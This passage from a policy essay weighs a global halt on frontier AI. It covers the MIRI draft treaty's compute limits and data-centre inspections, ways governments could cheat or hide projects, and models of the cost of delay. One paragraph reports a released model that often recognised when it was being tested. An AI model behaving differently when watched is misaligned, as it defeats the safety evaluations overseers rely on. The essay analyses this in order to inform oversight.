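| CFCs | Moderate, from existing sales | Little | A limited number of producers | Moderate, since the gases show up in the air | New chemicals within years |
| Biological weapons | None | Uncertain but potentially large | Many states | Very low | Nuclear weapons, for a few states |
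| Frontier AI | Very large and fast | Potentially decisive | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese | Buildings visible, work inside hidden | Existing models and narrow AI, for some uses |

None of these technologies offered companies as much financial gain as AI does. CFCs come closest because their producers also had sales to protect, but CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. Nuclear plants take decades to pay for themselves, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew roughly twelvefold in a year.

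In military value, AI most resembles biological weapons, where cheating was worst. Erdil and Besiroglu instead compare AI to nuclear arms control, which has worked imperfectly and has not stopped more countries from getting the bomb. Maas finds the same history encouraging because most nuclear programmes ended without producing a bomb. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters for AI depends on how much harm a single violator could do. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that prevents half of them roughly halves the danger. But AI Impacts points out that one powerful AI system might threaten the whole world, in which case nuclear regulation's success rate would not be good enough.

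The most encouraging sign that AI could be slowed is that only a few companies can train frontier models today, about as few as the main producers of CFCs. But He Jiankui needed only a small team and a widely available tool to edit human embryos, and frontier AI could also come within reach of smaller groups if better algorithms keep cutting the cost of training.

A large data centre is as hard to hide as a power station, but AI Impacts notes that outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is training an AI model or updating a search engine. The Soviet Union used the same kind of ambiguity to hide weapons research among civilian medicine. Whether nuclear inspections can serve as a model for AI therefore depends on what inspectors could learn about the work inside a data centre.

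AI partly resembles CFCs in having substitutes, since Aguirre's tool AI could do some of the work that companies want from more general systems. People can also create substitutes on purpose. Drago describes how governments and investors supported renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels. Substitutes would make more general systems less attractive to a company that wants to sell medical software, but not to a government that wants a decisive military advantage or a company that wants to replace most human workers, because the substitutes would lack the abilities those two need.

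Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint, but he also warns against optimism about restraining AI. Projects were easier to abandon when they took many years to produce anything useful, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He found these features absent or weaker in AI in 2022, and the first is clearly absent now, because companies earn money from every generation of models on the way to superintelligence.

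### What a list of cases can prove

People are more likely to remember weapons that governments built than ones they abandoned. Maas argues that people also wrongly assume that the abandoned technologies could never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build them. For both reasons, the known cases probably understate how often people have held back from building a technology. But the benefits of an abandoned project are never fully tested, so some of the technologies on these lists may have been worth much less than their supporters thought. Strep A vaccines, for example, might have failed in trials, as many vaccines do.

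The estimates of lost value are rough. In its table of cases, AI Impacts estimates that rejecting nuclear power forgoes $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but its summary of the same research gives a figure in the tens of billions. Even a precise total would not show how strongly anyone was tempted to go ahead, since that depends on who would have received the money.

Such lists also can't show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people gave up substantial value out of concern for harm that would not directly affect them. By design, it leaves out cases where people had the same concerns and went ahead. Its cases can refute the claim that valuable technologies always get built, but they aren't a basis for estimating the chance that the next one will be stopped.

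Fisher and Severini (2025) go further in *Making AI Inevitable*, arguing that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, not about the technology itself. The opposite readings of nuclear history fit this claim well. But part of the dispute is factual. Whatever their views on how technology changes, researchers can measure how fast training costs fall, and governments can find out whether a rival's data centres are open to inspection.

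Slowing a technology is also much easier than stopping it, and Grace deliberately counts both. Nuclear power became rarer and more expensive but never stopped. The recombinant DNA pause stopped only some experiments and ended within a year. CFC production stopped almost everywhere, but the phase-out took rich countries more than eight years from the signing of the treaty and poorer countries more than twenty. A halt on frontier AI would have to begin much faster than that, even though far larger profits are at stake. But a conditional halt would not have to be permanent, and several of these restraints have already lasted for decades.

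## Whether a halt could be enforced

OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They did not say what the regime would need to monitor. With present technology, it would mostly need to monitor a few chip factories, some very large data centers and several thousand researchers. It would have to monitor nearly everyone if developers learned to build dangerous systems on ordinary computers.

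### What inspectors could see

Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, according to Scher and colleagues, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies' plants could count new chips as they leave. They would need access to Chinese plants too, because China is building its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips.

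Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. They are usually counted in H100s, an Nvidia chip that draws about 700 watts. A data centre with several hundred thousand H100s uses as much electricity as a small city, so satellites can spot its power lines and heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The range is wide because people know little about where these chips are.

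Inspectors have to go inside a data centre to learn whether it is training a new model or only running an existing one. Training currently requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so inspectors could require connections between chips to be too slow for training. They could also measure power use, or rerun some of the operator's declared work and compare the results.

All this requires people on site. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use even if a state secretly tampered with them, and they knew of no significant progress since. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to stay in the building or make sure the chips are switched off. Nuclear oversight offers precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear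 plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Inspecting AI would be more delicate, though, because inspectors would have to examine software that companies and armies want to keep secret.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues turned these methods into a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its executive council, and every other country could join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty would therefore keep AI chips from countries that stayed outside it. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining,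 as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The draft sets these limits, with training compute in operations:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> | Nobody may do this without an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> | Nobody may do this |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
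| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> | Developers need no approval |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s together | Owners must use a declared and monitored site |

The upper limit on training is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The limit on chips fits the limits on training, since 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit.

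Governments would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared sites, where the owners could still use them remotely. The draft's appendix gives a less optimistic timeline, in which governments would be monitoring the largest clusters on the first day and those with more than 100 chips by day 100, but would need two years to reach the smallest. Most chips are in large data centres, so only a small share would remain unregistered for long, but the total stock is so large that this share could still be enough for a forbidden training run.

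If one country suspected another of hiding a project, it could ask for an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. However, the executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft's rule is closer to the Security Council veto that shielded the Soviet biological weapons programme. Cheating would still be risky, because a refusal would look suspicious and both countries would keep spying on each other. But a false suspicion could do as much damage as a true one if no inspection took place.

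Penalties for cheating begin with sanctions and the loss of AI hardware. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or bomb data centres, and the other parties would agree in advance not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. This threat may deter a small country, but it is hardly credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

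Between those two countries, the main penalty for cheating would be that the other resumes development. In the game with two developers, this could be enough to deter cheating if inspectors work quickly. At a loss of 100, a cheater gains 3 per round until the rival notices and also resumes, then loses 4 per round. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if it stays hidden for long or gains so large a lead that the rival responds too late.

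The treaty would have no end date. Governments might lift its restrictions once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and broadly agreed on what works, if other conditions were also met. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters. That requirement is the least realistic part of the draft. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, and a superpower that had decided to resume AI development would have even less reason to dismantle its data centres first.

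### How better algorithms erode the limits

Suppose training a frontier model took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly what outside analysts estimate for the largest runs of 2025. That is 500 times the draft's upper limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, developers can match the model within the limit after t = ln 500 / ln r years.

Similarly, 16 H100s, which nobody would monitor, can perform about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a year of training. The compute needed would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 before they could do the same.

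| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10<sup>24</sup> operations are enough | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Sixfold | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Sixteenfold | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Sixtyfold | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, so the draft's limit might last anywhere from less than two years to most of a decade. At every rate, unmonitored clusters reach the same capability within about seven months of when the legal limit fails. Cutting the limit tenfold would make it last only about two years longer at the threefold rate and ten months longer at the sixteenfold rate, and it would also stop more harmless work.

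These figures partly overstate the problem. The draft lets people keep running existing models, so a developer who matches one of them creates nothing new. If a dangerous model needs ten times as much compute as today's largest, that also adds about two years at the threefold rate. The companies that achieved the past gains ran many large experiments, which a halt would prevent, so progress would probably slow even if research remained legal.

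However, progress is uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at threefold a year. Governments would have little warning of another such discovery. To make a halt last for decades, they would have to restrict research on algorithms as well as the use of chips.

### What restricting research would cost

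The draft would restrict research on training methods, chips, and training outside monitored sites. For the most dangerous topics, countries would have to stop people from doing, teaching, funding or publishing such research. The American and Chinese governments would interview researchers and could keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations.

Few people would face the closest monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But a ban on teaching and publishing would also affect many of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences.

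The United States has restricted technical knowledge before. Under a 1946 law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Whether this violates freedom of speech is still unsettled, because the government dropped a case in 1979 that might have decided it. Until 1996 the United States also treated much encryption technology as a weapon and controlled its export. AI research resembles encryption more than nuclear weapons in that much of it takes place in companies and universities and much is already public.

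A halt would also affect scientists in other fields, because permitted research on applications is hard to separate from forbidden research on general capabilities. Biologists use transformers to model proteins, so a cheaper way to train a protein model might also be a cheaper way to train a chatbot. Officials would have to decide case by case and, like nuclear regulators, would have little reason to be lenient. Restrictions on efficient chips would also make existing AI services use more electricity. Scher and colleagues hope that the damage outside AI will be negligible, which seems too optimistic.

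They also accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present race is worse for freedom because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a strong reply for readers who think superintelligence is close, while those who doubt it will see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against something that may not happen.

### How governments could lose the chance

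Barnett, who also works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft, asks whether governments that do not want a halt now could impose one later. His answer also matters to people who only want to slow AI, since they would need much of the same monitoring.

He describes several ways in which governments could lose this ability, some much easier to undo than others. Leaders who refuse inspections can change their minds, and voters can overcome corporate lobbying. Governments would find it difficult to recover chips that have spread to many small owners or hidden sites, and almost impossible to make people forget a better algorithm or to get rid of a dangerous model.

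A trained model is hard to get rid of because running it takes far less hardware than training it. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few chips can run it. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even a company that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival government that it had done so. Inspectors can concentrate on the largest data centres before a dangerous model exists, but afterwards they would have to watch every small cluster that might run a copy.

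Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could do enough AI research to help build a catastrophic successor. Once such a model existed, restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less.

Barnett thinks nobody will be able to tell in advance when it is too late to act, so governments should act early. Taken alone, this argument is too broad, because it would have justified the same urgency in any earlier year. It is more persuasive for precautions that require little sacrifice than for a halt, and most of his recommendations are precautions of that kind.

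#### Open-weight models

Some companies, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, change and run them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft's upper limit on training, and many of them were open. Governments cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the draft restricts only large amounts of further training, which would still require many chips.

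This compromise is sensible as long as the published models are harmless. It would let clinics and schools keep a useful tool if a halt made AI companies fail. But if a company published a dangerous model before a halt began, the halt could stop others from building a more capable one but do little about the model people already had. Governments that want to keep the option of a halt therefore need to decide what companies may publish well before deciding whether to stop training.

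#### Secret state projects

A government could also sign an agreement and continue developing AI in secret, perhaps inside its armed forces. Scher and colleagues think that large secret AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments may build them as they come to see AI's military importance. Even an honest government would struggle to convince its rivals that its military data centres were not training AI.

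The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the START treaties, which let each side inspect the other's nuclear missile sites despite deep distrust. But missile inspectors could check compliance by counting and measuring, while an inspector in an intelligence agency's data centre might see secrets unrelated to AI. The draft treaty would allow less physical access at sensitive sites and rely more on technical checks. This makes it easier to accept but weakens inspections where rivals will be most suspicious.

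A secret project would still be hard to hide completely. It would need chips, electricity and some of the few people who can do frontier research, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to help and propose offering them asylum. But the Soviet Union hid the true size of its biological weapons programme for years despite the programme's many employees, so relying on whistleblowers would be risky. A frontier AI project would be much more conspicuous, so foreign agencies would probably discover it sooner. How much sooner depends on how small such projects can become, which again depends on algorithms.

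#### What governments would have to do first

Barnett recommends monitoring measures that would not stop any training. He wants governments to locate AI chips at home and abroad, and to require that new chips report their location. He would have small customers rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in places that inspectors can visit. Companies would have to report their models' capabilities and serious incidents, and governments would pay for better monitoring technology. The US and China could also begin to tell each other where their main AI data centres are.

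Barnett recommends export controls to keep chipmaking in a small number of countries, because a few factories are easier to monitor than many. This works against the other recommendations, because the controls give China a strong reason to build its own factories. China has already rejected one American proposal for a slowdown that came with chip controls. The United States may keep the supply chain concentrated for a few more years but lose the Chinese cooperation that would make that concentration useful.

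### Whether there is the political will

Scher and colleagues believed their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist.

Public support for the general idea is broader. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. The political figures who signed ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to Susan Rice, who served under Presidents Obama and Biden. But the statement is a single sentence that does not mention inspections, penalties or limits on research, so someone could sign it and still reject the MIRI draft.

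Polls have a similar weakness. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted the fastest possible development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and the 64 per cent includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who want proof of safety first.

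In the spring of 2025 Gallup, which does not campaign on the issue, asked Americans a milder question. They could choose to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Both results suggest that American politicians could restrict AI without offending most voters. Neither poll covered whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or go without better models for decades. Both polls also took place before the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, so they may be out of date.

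Governments have moved more slowly. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the talks and incident channel they agreed to in September 2026. The announcements differ mainly in the name of the talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name is misleading because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The two countries have not agreed to talk specifically about systems that far exceed human abilities.

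InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents each side would report or what information it would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to warn each other. Barnett also recommends mandatory reporting, so a working channel would give governments part of what they need for a halt. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

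The US and China have since agreed on a little more. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected both sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A promise about military decisions would not limit how capable AI becomes, and neither account mentions a way to check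 compliance.

On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He added that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted that new American restrictions on AI chips were also straining relations with China. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

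Scher and colleagues had outlined how such talks might lead to their proposed treaty. Governments would begin by issuing joint declarations and exchanging information, then open secure channels and warn each other of large training runs. They would accept limits and inspections only later. The United States and China have taken some of the early steps but have not accepted limits or inspections.

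Arms control also began with small steps, and its pace varied greatly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and banned most nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If AI talks took nine years to get from an incident channel to binding limits, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost 20,000-fold, even if it fell only threefold a year. Limits like those in the MIRI draft would then come too late to stop developers from matching today's frontier models on small, unmonitored clusters.

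## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk

Amodei calls a halt to AI development undesirable as well as infeasible. Even if every developer stopped, people would die during the halt who might have lived with more capable AI. Whether a halt would be wrong depends on how many such people there are and how much the halt would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

### A break-even sum

Bostrom (2026) estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If AI would prevent half of these deaths, a year's delay would result in 31 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or about 0.37 per cent of the population. The delay would still save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.37 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent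 to 9.6.

The sum doesn't assume that cures arrive on the same day as the AI. If they take 20 years to reach patients, a year's delay moves them to year 21, and people still lose one year of their full effect. Other assumptions change the answer more:

| What AI would do, and how to count it | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 |
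| Prevents half of deaths | 0.37 |
| Prevents all deaths | 0.75 |
| Prevents half, and each person saved gains 10 years, while extinction costs everyone 40 | 0.09 |
| Prevents half, but only after 20 years, with future lives discounted at 3 per cent a year | 0.21 |
| Prevents half if it goes well, but has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone | 0.19 |

The fourth row is lower because most people who die in a given year are old, and would gain fewer years from a cure than the average person would lose in a catastrophe. The last row is lower because AI saves nobody if it goes wrong, so people give up less by waiting for a very dangerous technology than for a safe one. A smaller catastrophe raises the threshold, so if the worst likely outcome would kill a tenth of humanity, a year's delay has to lower its chance by 3.7 percentage points to be worthwhile.

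The table doesn't include how much a year of delay would lower the risk. If developers learned nothing in that year, the reduction could be zero, and 31 million people would have died for no benefit. A delay also can't remove more risk than there is, so somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent should reject a halt of more than about three years, even one that made AI perfectly safe. Somebody who puts it at 0.3 per cent should reject even a single year.

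Many researchers think the risk is much higher than that. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if developers go as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If disaster meant that everyone dies, a ten-year halt would break even if it lowered the risk from 50 per cent to 48. Christiano's estimate is a judgement and could be far too high, but if the true risk is anywhere close to it, even modest progress in safety would justify a long wait.

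Large benefits change this comparison less than people often suppose. If AI would give everyone who lives to see it another thousand years, then someone who dies during a delay loses a thousand years, and in a catastrophe everyone does. The thousand years cancel out, so what matters is whether the delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who die waiting. For most people a delay only postpones the benefits, whereas extinction would deprive everyone of them. The size of the benefits is therefore a strong argument against giving up such AI permanently, but a much weaker one against delaying it.

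### Counting people who are not yet born

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. He assumed that a life in the distant future matters as much as one today, and that our descendants could settle other star systems and live there for billions of years. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Every second of delay would prevent an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would prevent all future lives. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point would save ten million years of it on average, while a year's delay would lose only one.

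On this view, the people who die during a delay hardly affect the answer. The reason to limit the delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have helped prevent. If those dangers together had a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity each year, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs dangers of this kind against the danger of AI itself. Its author was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In this model, selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks because they lose more by waiting.

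*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* questions whether AI would destroy the long future at all. If AI systems replaced people, that would be a disaster for the eight billion now alive, but intelligence from Earth could still spread through the universe. The loss would then be confined to the present generation, and Bostrom's 2003 argument would no longer apply. The logic is fair, but it assumes that the AI systems would value something worth having or have lives that go well for them, and nobody knows whether either would be true.

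Many readers will not share the moral view behind *Astronomical Waste*. Governments give very little weight to people who might live a million years from now, and halting AI development would require people who are ill today to make a sacrifice for those future people.

### Counting only people now alive

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have dangerous surgery. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, just as everyone now alive will die if nobody finds a way to stop ageing.

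He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

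This figure is the break-even risk when the only choices are building AI now or never building it, and most supporters of a halt propose neither. It also depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If AI raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give 33 per cent. Discounting also lowers the figure. At 3 per cent a year, a rate Bostrom uses later in the paper, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the acceptable risk falls to 44 per cent.

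How much risk is acceptable also depends on people's attitudes to risk. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He accounts for this with a standard measure of risk aversion, which he sets at 0.26 based on health economics research. But someone with that level of risk aversion would still take the coin flip if winning tripled their remaining life, and many people would surely refuse. A higher value would lower the acceptable risk further.

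#### When to launch

The rest of the paper deals with the more useful question of how long to wait while safety work makes AI less dangerous. In Bostrom's models, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the risk is low to begin with. When the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years and rarely reaches ten. An early launch is also better if safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because people gain little by waiting. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

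Bostrom then supposes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system. He assumes a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, about a year of fairly fast progress, several slower years, and very little after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, usually for a few months or a few years. Speeding up development can even be best. In one scenario where AGI would normally take five years, the best time to launch it, at one level of risk, is after 1.3 years.

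Much of this follows from the assumed burst of progress, which nobody has measured. The plan also requires a developer to keep a finished, possibly dangerous system secure while studying it. Christiano doubts that companies could do this. He thinks that if they built very powerful AI and delayed its release, there is a good chance it would leak or somebody would steal it. He would rather pause progress in AI algorithms earlier, until security and alignment are ready. If he is right about security, Bostrom's plan would have developers pause when it is most dangerous to do so.

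In another version of the model, developers test the system repeatedly and launch early if it keeps passing. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if they let the results change their decision. The release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest large model, suggests two problems with this approach. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

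Bostrom's waiting times also depend on his death rate. He uses a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of 0.75 per cent. The real rate is lower because so many people are young, and it will rise as they age, but over a short delay the difference is large.

For example, let p be the chance of catastrophe, and suppose that safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by 0.1p. But some people die that year who would have lived if AI had gone well, an expected loss of 0.025(1 − p) at Bostrom's death rate. Waiting is worthwhile until p has fallen to 20 per cent. At the actual rate, the loss is 0.0075(1 − p), and waiting is worthwhile until p has fallen to about 7 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, that means waiting about 19 years instead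 of nine. Nineteen years is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the lower rate clearly supports a longer wait than the one his models imply.

#### Whose interests count most

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The best date is earlier if policymakers give extra weight to the worst-off, as many ethicists recommend. It is later if a life is complete at about 70 and the years after that add little, because the young then have much more at stake than the old. Bostrom rejects this view of a complete life, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

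The statistician Olle Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from an early launch than most people. But in *Full speed ahead* he calls the paper's support for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances, and he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He seems to disagree with Bostrom less about how to value old people's lives than about how dangerous the present race is.

In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader worried that people would quote the paper as vague support for going faster, although its calculations leave out almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral view on its own, but that it could be one part of a more plausible one. He had already warned readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had also planned to include future generations in the analysis,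 but set that aside because the paper was getting too long. The paper therefore doesn't retract what he wrote in 2003. Across the two papers, the acceptable delay ranges from a few months to millions of years, depending on who counts.

### Extra wealth and extra years of life

Bostrom is mainly concerned with health, but AI might also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones examined how much risk that would be worth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grow by 10 per cent a year, but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year it runs. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth it has gained, but consumption then stops growing.

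In Jones's example, running AI for another year raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Whether the gain justifies the risk depends on how much people value being alive. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in that year, which makes the risk equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so society should start running AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose and each further gain matters less to them, so at some point they should stop.

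How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ (gamma). A person who becomes ten times richer values an extra dollar a tenth as much as before if γ is 1, and a hundredth as much if γ is 2.

| γ | Years to run AI | Consumption at the end, compared with the start | Chance that everyone has died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
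| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Changing γ from 1 to 2 changes the model's recommendation from an enormous gamble to a cautious one, even though AI is equally productive and dangerous in both cases. Economists often use values in this range, so the model can't settle the question. The result also depends on the yearly risk. If it were 2 per cent, the risk in the first year would be equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption, against a gain of 10 per cent, and society should not start at all.

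Jones also considers AI that saves lives. As Bostrom notes in his summary of the paper, society should then tolerate a much larger total risk. An extra healthy year doesn't lose value the way a second car does, and people will accept more danger to save lives than to gain money. So the case for taking large risks with AI depends far more on its medical benefits than on economic growth. If AI made people rich but did little for their health, anyone with a γ of 2 or more should be very careful with it.

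The model is less informative about a pause. In it, running AI carries a yearly risk that never falls, so it leaves out the main reason for waiting, which is to make AI safer first.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause serious harm. Industries that have already adopted it can't easily give it up. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that it is harmless, so the best policy in the model is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. Without regulation, companies adopt it too quickly because they don't pay for all the harm they cause.

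They also find that a more powerful technology can justify slower adoption. If the possible harm grows in proportion to the productivity gain, faster growth means that more is at stake while people are still learning, so waiting becomes more valuable. But the model is about how widely people use a technology, and it assumes that society survives the harm and learns from it. It therefore supports slow deployment in hospitals or banks better than it supports a halt on training. Society also can't learn about extinction by waiting for it to happen, and several years without a disaster from weak AI systems would be little evidence about the safety of a much stronger one.

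### People who die waiting

Weighing delay against risk in percentages can obscure the people affected. A treatment that arrives three years late is no help to someone who has died of an incurable tumour in the meantime. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* argues that anyone who thinks people might cure cancer by 2200 should expect advanced AI to have a good chance of doing so much sooner. On that view, slowing AI down means letting people die. The argument is hard to dismiss because it holds for any treatment that AI would in fact have delivered.

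Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* replies that AI may not deliver the promised cures. Its guest Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, says companies use a false promise of cures to justify a dangerous race. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* gives a more specific reason for doubt. AlphaFold's developers could train it on a huge public collection of protein structures and check its answers with existing methods. No such collection exists for cancer, and scientists must wait for patients to age to gather much of the data they need.

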